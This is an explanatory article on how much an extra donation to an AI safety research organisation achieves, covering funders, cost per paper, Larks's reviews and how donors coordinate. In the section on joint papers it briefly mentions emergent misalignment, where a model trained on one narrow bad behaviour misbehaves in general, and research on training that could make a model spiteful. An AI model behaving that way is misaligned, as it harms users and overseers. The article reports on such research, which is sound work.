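# Marginal and average funding: what an additional donation to an AI safety research organisation produces

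## Total, average and marginal research output

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through unintended behaviour or deliberate misuse. Outside the AI companies, the groups that do this research depend largely on grants and donations. A donor can calculate a group's average cost per paper by dividing last year's budget by the number of papers it published, but that average describes money already spent. A further donation pays for what the group does next, and the cost of one more paper, which economists call the marginal cost, may be far higher or lower than the average. The distinction matters for any charity, but it is especially awkward for research groups because most of them are small and several funders often pay for the same work.

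### Who does the research and who pays for it

University groups usually form around a professor who supervises doctoral students and postdocs (researchers in fixed-term posts after a doctorate). The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, is one of the older examples. Independent nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI employ their researchers directly. Training fellowships take in newcomers for a few months. Two of them, MATS and SPAR, pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to join the field. Many research institutes also run fellowships or visitor programmes, so these categories overlap. Private donors seldom fund the safety teams in AI companies and governments.

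*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted 67 active organisations in technical safety research, with 604 full-time-equivalent staff, or about nine each. Another 500 people worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The count is probably too low. A commenter from CHAI said the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing.

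These organisations spend their money on people, computing, premises and administration. Computing can be a substantial expense. For example, MATS offered each fellow in its autumn 2026 cohort a computing budget of $8,000 a month and a stipend of $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel, according to the announcement *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of grantmakers, puts expected giving in 2026 at about $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation,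 about $200 million for Longview Philanthropy, and about $64 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn and now also from Moskovitz. Manifund warns that many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses.

Companies and governments also contribute. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI paid into a fund for outside safety researchers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and the UK AI Security Institute has a pooled research fund of more than £27 million. One organisation may draw on many of these sources at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's principal supporters for a single year. Each funder can change its own grant when another donor gives.

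### Definitions

Suppose a group with a yearly budget of B dollars produces Q(B) papers. Papers are a crude unit because they differ enormously in value and leave out training, software and advice, but they are easy to count. Q(B) is the group's **total output**. Its **average cost** per paper is B ÷ Q(B) dollars, and its average output per dollar is Q(B) ÷ B papers.

If the budget rises by ΔB and output rises by ΔQ as a result, ΔQ is the **marginal output** of that extra money, and ΔB ÷ ΔQ is the **marginal cost** of a paper. On a graph of output against budget, average output per dollar is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the group's current point on the curve. Marginal output per dollar is the slope of the curve at that point, and it can differ from the average by any amount.

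The ratio of the marginal slope to the average slope is the elasticity of output with respect to budget. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10% larger budget raises output by about 5%, and the next dollar produces half as much as the average dollar so far. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) applies this ratio to spending on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Cunningham, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, argues that agents tend either to do a task more cheaply than a person or to fail at it whatever one spends. Someone who pays for agents therefore solves many problems cheaply and is then left with problems that more spending won't solve, so the average return is high and the marginal return is low. On this argument, a safety group that spends heavily on agents should be wary of assuming that its next dollar will produce as much as its average dollar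 has. Cunningham offers the pattern only as a broad generalisation, and the range of tasks that agents can do changes whenever the models improve.

**Counterfactual impact** is the difference between what happens with a donation and what would have happened without it. The World Bank's *Impact evaluation in practice*, a handbook on evaluating development programmes, writes the idea as

α = (Y | P = 1) − (Y | P = 0)

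where α is the impact, Y is the outcome of interest, and P is 1 if the programme takes place and 0 if it does not. Both outcomes belong to the same moment in time, so nobody can ever observe both. An evaluator has to estimate the second.

Results from the year before a programme are a poor guide to what would have happened without it. In the handbook's example, farmers who receive small loans for fertiliser harvest 1,100 kilograms of rice per hectare, up from 1,000 the year before. The loans added more than 100 kilograms if a drought that year would otherwise have reduced the harvest, and less if better weather would have increased it anyway. Similarly, if a research group writes 20 papers one year and 23 the next, after a large gift, the extra three might have come from the gift or from several doctoral students reaching their final year together.

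The official use of a gift is also a poor guide to what the gift produces. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, treats these as separate questions. A donor may earmark $120,000 for a postdoc who goes on to publish papers. But if the group would have hired the same person out of its general funds, the donation in effect paid for whatever the group did with the general funds this freed up.

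### Why the next paper may cost more or less than the average one

OpenStax's *7.3 Costs in the Short Run*, a chapter of an economics textbook, uses a barber shop to show that marginal cost can be below or above average cost. The shop pays $160 a day for space and equipment, however many customers come in, and $80 a day for each barber. One barber gives 16 haircuts a day. Two can divide the work and give 40, with fewer interruptions. The 24 extra haircuts cost $80, or $3.33 each, while the average cost of all 40 is $8. The sixth barber works in a crowded shop and adds only four haircuts, at $20 each, while the average is $7.62. A seventh gets in the way and reduces the daily total from 84 to 82.

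Research groups show both parts of this pattern. A group that has signed a lease, hired an administrator and built its software does not have to do so again for one more researcher. These are fixed costs, which stay the same as output grows, so they count towards the average cost of past papers but not the marginal cost of the next one. A second or third colleague may also make the others more productive, for example when an engineer takes over two theorists' experiments.

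Other things push the marginal cost up. A group normally hires the best applicants it can get, so with more money it would probably hire someone it has so far passed over. New researchers also need supervision, and a professor with ten students has less time for an eleventh than they had for the first. *Room for more funding*, an encyclopedia entry for donors, draws the usual conclusion that where returns diminish, past average effectiveness will overstate what extra money does. That holds only if diminishing returns outweigh the saving on fixed costs. For a young group with a half-empty office, the past average may well understate what extra money does.

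The effect of a donation also depends on its size. The 2025 field count listed ten full-time staff at Redwood Research. In 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that its grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Growth of that kind raises costs that would stay fixed after a smaller donation, and the papers per dollar of a ten-person laboratory are weak evidence of how much a larger organisation would produce.

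Average output is the right figure for a funder who supplies a group's entire budget, and without whom the group would close, because that funder is choosing between all of the group's output and none of it. The marginal figure matters for everyone who gives to a group that will exist anyway.

### An invented research group

All the numbers in this example are invented. A university group spends $2 million a year. Of this, $0.8 million is fixed: premises, administration, the director's salary, shared equipment. The remaining $1.2 million pays for ten researchers at $120,000 each, and together they write 20 papers a year. The average cost is $2 million ÷ 20, or $100,000 per paper. (Costs per paper at real groups are a separate matter.)

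A donor now gives $120,000, and the group hires an eleventh researcher. If the new researcher is as productive as the others, the group gains two papers, at $60,000 each. This is well below the average cost per paper because the gift does not have to cover any of the $0.8 million in fixed costs.

If the newcomer is half as productive, perhaps because the director has little time left for supervision, the group gains one paper at a marginal cost of $120,000. Suppose other funders also notice the gift and cut their own grants by a third of its amount, or $40,000, an effect economists call displacement. The group then gains only $80,000, which funds two thirds of a researcher-year and, at the lower productivity, produces two thirds of a paper. Since the donor gave $120,000, the cost to the donor is $180,000 per paper.

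| Invented case | Increase in the group's budget | Extra papers | Donation per extra paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| New researcher as productive as the others | $120,000 | 2 | $60,000 |
| New researcher half as productive | $120,000 | 1 | $120,000 |
| Half as productive, and other funders withdraw $40,000 | $80,000 | 0.67 | $180,000 |

The donor's result varies by a factor of three, but the difference would be hard to see in the group's accounts. After the first hire, the group spends $2.12 million on 22 papers, an average of about $96,400 per paper. After the second, it spends the same amount on 21 papers, an average of about $101,000. In the third case, it spends $2.08 million on 20.67 papers, an average of about $100,600. One year's addition is small compared with the rest of the group's work, so even a very cheap or very expensive extra paper barely changes the average.

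### Spending in steps

Two thirds of a researcher is a simplification, because a group cannot usually hire a fraction of a postdoc. A gift of $60,000 to the hypothetical group may go unspent until someone gives another $60,000. Output then rises in steps as the budget grows. Between steps, the marginal output of a dollar is zero, but the dollar that completes the funding for another hire adds a whole researcher-year.

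Factory costs can follow the same pattern. *6.4 Cost Behavior*, a textbook chapter on managerial accounting, gives the example of a quality inspector on a fixed salary who can check at most 80 units in a shift. Up to that limit, each additional unit adds no inspection cost. To inspect an eighty-first, the firm must pay overtime or hire a second inspector. A second inspector doubles capacity to 160, but the firm still owes the extra salary if demand drops again. The range of output over which a cost holds steady is called its relevant range.

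Supervision works much like inspection. Suppose the director of the invented group can supervise twelve people, and any more would require a second senior researcher, who costs $300,000 a year, manages others and writes no papers. If all hires are equally productive, the eleventh and twelfth researchers add papers at $60,000 each. The thirteenth requires $420,000 for two papers, or $210,000 each, so a donor who judged by the twelfth hire would greatly underestimate the cost. From the fourteenth hire on, the cost returns to $60,000 per paper until the second supervisor also reaches capacity.

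Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, generalise this into a criticism of how evaluators rank charities. An evaluator can calculate the average return by dividing all past benefits by all past costs or, with better records, estimate the return on the last dollar by dividing the latest change in benefits by the latest change in costs. Either way, the evaluator then assumes that the next dollar will do about the same. Côté and Steuwer give the example of a farmer with a rock that takes two people to lift. The first worker achieves nothing, and the second lifts the rock. A farmer who expected the second worker to achieve as little as the first would never hire anybody. The same applies to a research project that needs both a theorist and an engineer.

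Their objection is strongest when the thresholds are huge and rare, as in their main cases, which concern the overthrow of harmful social customs. Hiring one postdoc is a smaller and more regular step, so a donor can reason with probabilities. Suppose the invented group saves spare donations and hires whenever they reach $120,000. Somebody who gives $60,000 without knowing how much has been saved has a one-in-two chance of triggering a hire. On average the gift is worth half a researcher-year, just as if the group could hire fractions of a researcher.

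That reasoning assumes that the group saves the money for a post, but it may not. *Returns functions and funding gaps* suggests that small, unexpected sums will probably go to the least cost-effective thing the organisation was prepared to do. An organisation that expects a large total, even in instalments, can plan around it and take more risk. Two groups that receive the same amount over a year might therefore use it quite differently.

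Even an organisation's own marginal cost figure needs care, because the cost can depend on how the organisation grows. Ryan Kidd, writing for MATS while it was raising money for 2026, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. MATS planned to enlarge its summer and winter cohorts from 100 fellows to 120, which at that price would cost an extra $816,000 per cohort. It also planned to add a third cohort in the autumn. Kidd's figure may fit both kinds of growth, but a new cohort requires another round of selection and more of the mentors' time over the year, so a few more places in an existing cohort could easily cost less per fellow.

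### From a donation to extra papers

A single line of multiplication covers the three cases of the invented group, and real ones too:

**extra papers = D × (1 − f) × s ÷ c × m**

D is the donation in dollars. The displaced share, f, is the fraction of it that other funders offset by giving less than they otherwise would, so the group's budget rises by D × (1 − f). The group spends a share s of that rise on additional work; the rest may go into reserves, for example. Dividing by c, the full cost of one more researcher for a year, converts dollars into researcher-years, and m is the number of papers that an extra researcher-year adds to the group's total. In the third invented case, the calculation is 120,000 × (1 − 1/3) × 1 ÷ 120,000 × 1, or 0.67 papers. The formula omits the fixed $0.8 million because the gift does not change it. If a gift is large enough to require a new supervisor or a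 second office, those costs belong in c.

Budolfson and Spears take the same approach to charity in general. They multiply the change in the charity's budget per dollar that an individual donates, the change in its activity per dollar of budget, and the change in good done per unit of activity. In the formula above, 1 − f corresponds to the first factor and s ÷ c to the second. The last factor, m, differs from theirs because it counts papers and doesn't measure how much good a paper does. Budolfson and Spears warn of "hidden zeros", factors that make the whole product zero however large the others are. They worry most about the link from donation to budget. If other funders withdraw a dollar for every dollar given, f is 1 and the donor adds nothing to the group's research, even if the group is excellent.

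Smaller errors multiply too. If the true values of 1 − f, s, 1 ÷ c and m are each a fifth lower than a donor's estimates, the number of extra papers is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of what the donor expected.

An easy mistake is to set the factor m to the average output of the researchers a group already employs. The invented group's ten researchers write 20 papers a year, an average of two each. Using two for m assumes that an eleventh researcher would do as well as the first ten, without taking up any of their time.

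## The average cost of a paper

Most evaluations of research groups begin with an average, because groups publish their papers and usually their spending, but no public record shows the effect of one more grant. The main series of evaluations for AI safety covered 2016 to 2021. Its pseudonymous author, Larks, read each year's papers, compared each organisation's productivity with the resources it had used, and donated accordingly. He told readers that comparing output with budget would give them a sense of average cost-effectiveness, and that they should then consider whether more money would do as well.

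### From a publication list to a cost per paper

An evaluator picks a period, normally a year, and lists what the organisation published in it. Larks wrote his first review before the end of December 2016, so he added papers from December 2015 to make up for the missing month. The evaluator then divides the organisation's spending over the same period by the number of papers. (Income won't do, since a group may receive three years' funding in one grant.)

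Larks's first review gives the figures needed to calculate cost per paper, though he did not rank organisations by it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a mathematical research group in Berkeley, spent about $1.75 million in 2016, and Larks discussed eight of its papers, which comes to about $219,000 each. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then part of Oxford University, spent £1.1 million, or about $1.38 million. Larks also discussed eight of its papers, so by this measure they cost about $173,000 each, a fifth less than MIRI's.

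Three of FHI's eight papers, though, dealt with catastrophic risks in general or with experiments that make viruses more dangerous. An evaluator interested only in AI would count five papers, at $276,000 each, which makes MIRI the cheaper of the two by a fifth. That comparison isn't quite fair to FHI either, because the evaluator should also leave out the money that paid for the other three, and Larks had only a single total for the whole institute. The problem is common among groups that study several risks. The *2024 Annual Report* of the small Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) lists five new publications, including a survey of 168 scientists about the origin of COVID-19 and a paper on climate change. Dropping those two without adjusting the budget raises the cost per paper by two thirds.

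An evaluator might also count only the best work. At the end of his first review, Larks named the five papers he thought most valuable that year. Two were MIRI's, a third was partly MIRI's, and a fourth was a collaboration between FHI and the AI company DeepMind. The fifth came mainly from Google and university researchers and had no real link to any organisation in the review. If only these papers count, MIRI's cost per paper is between $583,000 and $875,000, and FHI's is at least $1.38 million.

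A fuller version of the calculation has a place for each of these choices:

**average cost per paper = (E × r) ÷ Σ (a × t × w)**

E is the organisation's spending, and r is the share spent on the research in question. For each paper, a is the organisation's share of the authorship, t is the share of the paper that concerns AI safety, and w is a quality weight, which is 1 for an ordinary paper. Σ means the sum of a × t × w over all the papers. A plain count sets r, a, t and w to 1. Accounts rarely give r, and t and w are matters of judgement, so one evaluator's estimate of the cost per paper can be several times another's, even if they agree on every fact about the group.

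### What a paper count leaves out

GCRI spent $415,000 in 2021. Larks's review of that year covers five research papers that GCRI led, which comes to $83,000 each. GCRI's co-founder Seth Baum also co-wrote at least three papers led by people elsewhere. Counting those three in full gives eight papers at about $52,000 each. An evaluator who instead splits credit for each of the three equally among its authors would give GCRI a quarter of one, a third of another and a fifteenth of the last, for a total of 5.65 papers at about $73,000 each.

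If every group counts its joint papers in full, the same paper is counted several times and the field's average cost per paper looks lower than it is. For example, CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI, includes the group's part in the original paper on emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start behaving badly in general. Every other organisation in that collaboration can list the paper too. When an author had two affiliations, Larks credited the specialist organisation rather than the university. This makes it easier to compare specialist organisations with one another, but it makes them look cheaper than university groups.

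University groups have a compensating advantage, because their budgets can omit much of the cost of their authors' time. A university often pays a professor's salary out of its own funds, and a doctoral student may bring a fellowship from elsewhere. CHAI, the Berkeley centre, spent $1.25 million in 2021, and Larks discussed twelve of its papers and posts, which works out at about $104,000 each. He warned that these were only a sample of a very large output. If, for illustration, the university and other funders paid a further $750,000 for the authors' time, the full cost would be about $167,000 each. The lower figure describes what CHAI's own budget bought, but it depends on a subsidy that a new donation probably wouldn't increase, since Berkeley does not appoint another professor when a donor pays for another postdoc.

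Some organisations pay for papers that other organisations list as their own. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which spent $2.3 million in 2021, hires engineers and assistants for university groups. It doesn't require an acknowledgement, so its name may not appear on the papers it supports. Dividing each organisation's spending by the number of papers it lists therefore makes BERI look extremely expensive and understates the cost of papers from the groups it helps.

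Secrecy is a bigger problem. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results private by default, in case they helped people to build dangerous systems. It spent about $7.5 million in 2021, and Larks's review of that year covers one formal paper and three forum posts. That is $7.5 million per paper, or about $1.9 million if the posts count. Larks found the policy very awkward. He did not want to push researchers into publishing something dangerous to get funding, but a group that had found nothing could also say that its results were secret. He ended up giving the hidden work little credit. MIRI itself announced in December 2020 that its private research directions had been disappointing and that it was winding them down, so in this case the short publication list was a roughly accurate guide to what it had produced.

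Making a rule of this would be a mistake. CLR has not yet published its 2025 experiments on what kinds of training might make a model spiteful, and it keeps much of its strategy research private because the work mainly guides its own projects. Counting papers values such work at zero, which is probably too low.

### An example from recent accounts

GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI, spent $11.9 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The report describes 19 papers from that year, an average of about $626,000 per paper. Counting from GovAI's complete list of publications could lower this average but not raise it. Including three shorter pieces of analysis brings it down to about $541,000 per publication.

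GovAI spent much of that money on things other than papers. Of its 40 full-time staff at the end of the year, 17 were researchers. It also hosted 81 fellows for three months each, ran a policy course and advised governments and AI companies. About a fifth of the spending went on premises and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out the London office. If research's share of the budget matched its share of the staff, a paper cost about $266,000. This is a rough guess, since the fellows also do research. Accounting for shared authorship would push the figure back up, because three of the five papers that GovAI highlights have five to eight authors, not all of them on its staff.

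Growth distorts the average too. GovAI's spending almost doubled between 2024 and 2025, but at least two of the 19 papers came out in January 2025, so most of the work on them was done in 2024, when spending was lower. If every paper came out a year after the spending that produced it, the 19 papers would have been produced on a budget of a little over $6 million, or about $320,000 each instead of $626,000. The average overstates the cost of a paper at a growing group until its new staff begin to publish, and understates it at a shrinking group that is still publishing the work of people who have left.

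| Organisation and year | What counts | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| FHI, 2016 | All eight papers in Larks's review | $173,000 |
| FHI, 2016 | Five papers on AI, with no change to the budget | $276,000 |
| GCRI, 2021 | Five papers that it led | $83,000 |
| GCRI, 2021 | Those five and three joint papers, in full | $52,000 |
| MIRI, 2021 | One formal paper | $7.5 million |
| GovAI, 2025 | 19 papers, all spending | $626,000 |
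| GovAI, 2025 | 19 papers, 17/40 of spending | $266,000 |

The average also depends on what is counted. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026), from a group that studies trends in AI, reports "over a hundred outputs" for the year and more than $10 million raised, or roughly $100,000 per output. This is much lower than GovAI's $626,000, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because an output need not be a paper and money raised isn't the same as money spent.

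### Paper counts and AI-assisted writing

Even a crude count of papers had some meaning when each one was hard work to write. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the online repository where most AI researchers post their papers, limited how many each person can submit. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that before AI tools, people could only produce papers so fast, and volunteer moderators could restrict the few who far exceeded that limit. Nobody now knows where that limit is. Submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, so the first doubling took about eight years and the second took two. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out better rules and improves its moderation.

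Some of the increase is padding. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv has complained about "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies split into several articles, and dense papers written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault's publication that a fairly small proportion of authors submit a large number of the low-quality papers. A few such authors on a group's staff could make the group look much more productive.

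The new limit is two papers per person per calendar month, or 24 a year. The hypothetical group from the previous section, with ten researchers and a $2 million budget, could submit 240 papers a year within this limit. Doing so would reduce its average cost per paper from $100,000 to about $8,300, even if the group learned nothing new.

An evaluator can't simply apply a discount for AI, however. Boboris also says that the tools make parts of research faster and easier, and a group that uses them well may really be producing more. A count of papers no longer distinguishes such a group from one that publishes thin papers. It also doesn't allow a fair comparison between a group's current output and its output in 2020, or between the group and a rival that writes its papers more slowly. Any donor who rewards a low cost per paper gives researchers a reason to write thin ones.

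### Larks's judgements and the step to the margin

Larks partly avoided this problem by reading the papers. He observed that the field had no standard measure of success comparable to an investor's profits or the years of healthy life that a health charity can estimate. For each paper, he asked how much insight it added, how much progress it made on a problem, and whether someone with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. The last question is counterfactual, but it concerns the paper rather than the donation. He thought almost nobody else would do MIRI's mathematics, but expected companies to solve many of the practical problems of current AI systems themselves.

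Other judgements were more personal. Larks valued technical results above strategy essays, partly because a new theorem adds to the old ones, whereas a new overview of the field often replaces the last. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, a response to a later review, similarly reports that most strategy papers teach little, though a few early ones were extremely useful. Larks gave little weight to policy work aimed at the public and suspected that it did harm. In later reviews he also mildly preferred groups outside the San Francisco Bay Area. He generally did not check the proofs. A donor who thinks regulation is the best hope for safety could accept all of his facts and still reverse much of his ranking.

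In his 2017 review, Larks wrote that he had again failed to reduce charity selection "to a science" and had weighed productivity against resources subjectively. He singled out GCRI's productivity as especially noteworthy, given that its budget was about a tenth the size of others'.

In the first review, Larks also tried to work out what more money would do, partly by considering an organisation's size. He thought very small groups have advantages they lose as they grow, such as little need for coordination and founders who will work for almost nothing. Larger groups have already lost these, so he was keener to fund either very small organisations or relatively large ones. MIRI and FHI seemed to him to have made the transition from small to large, because people other than their founders had produced their best work that year.

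Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had suggested a more direct test when it evaluated MIRI. It asked to concentrate on papers by recent employees, since new donations would presumably pay for more people like them. Larks objected that a company can hide the decline of its main business by buying growth elsewhere, and that a research group might do the same with new staff. Suppose a group's existing researchers write ten papers a year. It hires two people who write four papers between them, while the older staff slip to eight. Counting only the newcomers' papers gives a gain of four, but the group's total has risen by only two. The objection is sound and is a reason to look at the change in the total as well, but recent hires' papers are still better evidence about the next hire than the founders' papers are.

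CHAI had opened only that August and had no average to adjust, so Larks reasoned from its funding, which already exceeded $5 million. If CHAI could not do substantial research with that, he thought, more money was unlikely to help unless it needed some larger sum to get started. He decided to split his main donation between MIRI and FHI, leaning towards MIRI, and to give a smaller amount to GCRI. FHI had cost less and its work seemed more likely to be useful, but MIRI's was harder to replace. He did not put numbers on any of these adjustments from average to marginal.

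By 2021, Larks thought that many of the organisations doing the best research were not especially attractive places to give. He wrote this conclusion in rot13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, so that readers could make up their own minds first. Many of these organisations were for-profit companies or already had strong funding for their current plans. Others disclosed too little for him to evaluate them. FHI, for example, had produced a paper that he called excellent, but Oxford had temporarily banned the institute from fundraising and it could not share its accounts.

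Larks gave instead to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual safety researchers, and said that BERI would probably have been his second choice. Neither exists mainly to publish papers, so a donor choosing by cost per paper would have picked neither. Larks had asked each organisation which other organisation it would most like to see funded, and the Long-Term Future Fund won easily, which gave his choice some support. Some of those who named it may have hoped for its grants, though he thought this was a small factor. He also declared many conflicts of interest and asked readers not to treat his choice as a recommendation.

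### Why AI safety has no equivalent of GiveWell

Larks stopped writing reviews after the 2021 one, and nobody took over. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone published estimates of the form "$10 million to this organisation would reduce the risk of extinction from AI by so much". He thought even rough estimates would be useful to donors. Several people who evaluate or fund AI safety work replied, and most explained why no such service existed.

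Michael Dickens, who has built cost-effectiveness models, said that no estimate of this kind could be nearly as rigorous as GiveWell's. Anyone could make a very rough one, but only by inventing numbers for the uncertain inputs. Readers would disagree widely about those numbers, and changing them would radically change the answer.

Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, added that the estimates would become outdated too quickly. She mentioned a study used by GiveWell that took eight years from start to publication, about two and a half times as long as ChatGPT had existed at the time. A line of safety research can go out of fashion within a few years, and an organisation with ties to one political party may lose most of its expected value in an election. She also thought that fewer small and medium-sized donors would act on the results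 than in global health. The comparisons Trazzi had hoped for with GiveWell's charities would depend on hard philosophical questions, such as how much future people count.

Austin, of Manifund, agreed about the uncertainty but also described incentives against publishing evaluations. AI safety is a close-knit field where opinions travel by word of mouth, and it takes a thick skin to publish criticism of people one knows. Large grantmakers have little to gain by publishing their analyses, since they will get their money either way, and a public mistake could hurt them. These obstacles would remain even if good estimates were easy to make, which suggests that the lack of a public evaluator is only weak evidence that evaluation is impossible.

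Past attempts give some support to both camps. Nuño Sempere's *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), which mostly left out the groups that Larks covered, warned against using its evaluations for real decisions. Sempere had counted two significant mistakes and about six minor ones in an earlier evaluation of 24 grants, and significant errors in at least three of the ten cases in another. In the discussion that Trazzi started, Dickens offered as a sample his model of AnimalHarmBench, a project concerned with AI systems and animal welfare. Within a few hours, Artūrs Kaņepājs replied that the project had cost about $30,000, roughly a tenth of what Dickens had assumed. Cost ought to be the easiest input to get right, so a tenfold error is discouraging. But the error was found because the model was public, and it might have gone unnoticed for years in a private estimate.

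Dickens thought that people should do more to quantify their beliefs, despite the problems. Neel Nanda thought a single ranking was doomed and suggested estimating what an extra million dollars would do under different sets of stated assumptions about AI. Donors could then use the estimate whose assumptions were closest to their own views. This would not settle the disagreements, but it would keep them separate from the calculations. It would also estimate the effect of the next million dollars rather than that of the last budget.

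Progress since then has been slow. In April 2026 Austin reported that Manifund had helped to publish one cost-effectiveness analysis, of YouTube channels about AI safety, and had no others in progress. Longview Philanthropy uses such estimates and looks for the best opportunities for a marginal donor, but its advice is for people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety.

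## How other funders respond to a donation

The formula for extra papers accounts for other funders' reactions through the displaced share, f, but it includes only effects within the group. Other funders usually spend the money they hold back elsewhere, and a donor who cares about the whole field should count the effects of that spending too.

### What displaced money pays for

Suppose a foundation thinks a group needs another $500,000 this year and plans to cover any shortfall in December. If a donor gives the group $120,000 in June, the foundation gives $380,000. The group still gets $500,000, and the foundation spends the $120,000 it saved on the best project it would otherwise have turned down. The donation has in effect paid for that other project. Donors sometimes call this "funging", from "fungible".

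If v₁ is the good done by an extra dollar at the group and v₂ is the good done by a dollar in the foundation's next-best grant, then

**effect per dollar donated = (1 − f) × v₁ + f × v₂**

In the third case of the invented group, other funders withdrew $40,000 after a gift of $120,000, and the calculation treated that $40,000 as lost. If the funders instead gave it to a second group, where an extra paper costs $160,000, it would add a quarter of a paper to the first group's two thirds, for a total of 0.92 papers. The cost to the donor would fall from $180,000 per paper to about $131,000. If the other funders withdrew the full $120,000 and gave it to the second group, that group would still gain 0.75 papers. The "hidden zero" that worried Budolfson and Spears therefore refers to the first group's own research, and the donation as a whole achieves nothing only if the other funders do nothing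 useful with the money they withdraw.

A foundation that ranks its options carefully will usually have a next-best grant that it considers slightly worse than the one it made. If it has many good options, displacement loses little value. But the donor may rank the options differently. Someone who gives to a mathematical group, and so frees up money at a foundation that prefers tests of current AI models, has in effect paid for tests. If the donor thinks those tests are worthless, v₂ is zero and displacement is as bad as it first looked.

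### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell faced this problem because it recommended charities to individuals and also advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) begins with two donors who each want to fill the same charity's funding gap and can each afford to. If either donor learns that the other will fill it, they have a reason to give nothing and support something else. Each therefore gains by hiding their plans and waiting for the other to pay. GiveWell preferred that both be honest about their plans and each pay half.

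The dilemma arises only if Alice and Bob disagree about where the spare money should go. Michelle Hutchinson, commenting on the post, suggested that Alice could fill the gap while Bob gave to whatever they jointly judged next best. If they shared the same values and information, neither would mind who paid for what. She admitted that similar values were a strong assumption.

Good Ventures expected to give slightly more that year than all of GiveWell's individual donors combined. If it had waited until the end of the December giving season, it could have brought every recommended charity to exactly its target. But an individual's choice between those charities would have had almost no effect, since Good Ventures would have offset it. GiveWell and Good Ventures decided to settle and announce the grants before the season began. GiveWell also decided not to publish frequent updates on how much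 each charity had raised, and to post a notice only when a charity seemed sure to raise as much as it could use well.

This still left some displacement from one year to the next, because donations this year could affect what GiveWell expected individuals to give next year. GiveWell thought the link was loose, partly because it aimed for round numbers in its grants. But rounding alone doesn't remove displacement on average. If a foundation rounds its grant to the nearest million dollars, a $100,000 gift has roughly a one-in-ten chance of reducing the grant by a million, so the expected reduction is still about $100,000.

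A harder case involved a donor who told GiveWell they planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor would have set the maximum at $8.3 million. If GiveWell had taken the planned gift into account, it would have directed $1 million less to SCI from other people, and SCI would have received $6.3 million in total. If the donor had not told GiveWell until the end of the season, SCI would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these two totals, at $6.8 million.

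In the formula, f would have been 1 if GiveWell had made full use of the information and 0 if the donor had concealed it. The compromise made it one half, so the donor's candour still reduced how much the donation added to SCI's total. David Barry, another commenter, proposed weighting each side's preferred outcome by the money behind it. On his preferred version, SCI's total would have risen by about $220,000, which makes f about 0.78. No figure is obviously correct, and GiveWell said it was improvising.

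Not all donors decide how much to give by estimating an organisation's funding gap. According to Open Philanthropy's (2016) notes of a conversation with the economist S. Nageeb Ali about research on why people give, many people feel a "warm glow" from contributing personally, and some give partly to be seen as altruistic. Both motives remain when someone else gives first, so displacement is likely to come mainly from professional funders who estimate these gaps.

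### Matching gifts and fixed shares

GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three ways for a large funder to respond to small donors. Good Ventures could wait until February and fill whatever funding gaps remained, which would fund the charities fully but give individuals a reason to stop donating. It could match individual gifts dollar for dollar, which would encourage them but let other people determine how much it gave and to which charities. Or it could commit to funding a fair share of each gap, whatever others gave.

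GiveWell chose the fixed share, with an exception for the most valuable opportunities. It recommended that Good Ventures give either the $24.9 million needed to cover all of these or half the total for a wider set of funding gaps, whichever was larger. The second amount was larger, at about $44.4 million. GiveWell chose 50% largely because a share based on its forecast of individual giving would have reintroduced displacement.

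*GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objected to treating other donors as opponents before they had done anything uncooperative, particularly when Good Ventures was so much larger than they were. If a charity is an excellent use of money, leaving half its funding gap open to influence other donors has an obvious downside. *How should large donors coordinate with small donors* includes an explanation from the funder's side. The large funder's own dollars would have done slightly more good filling the gaps, but it guessed that small donors would then have put their money to worse use, and that this loss would be greater. Leaving the gaps partly open was right only if that guess was right, and there is little good evidence on it.

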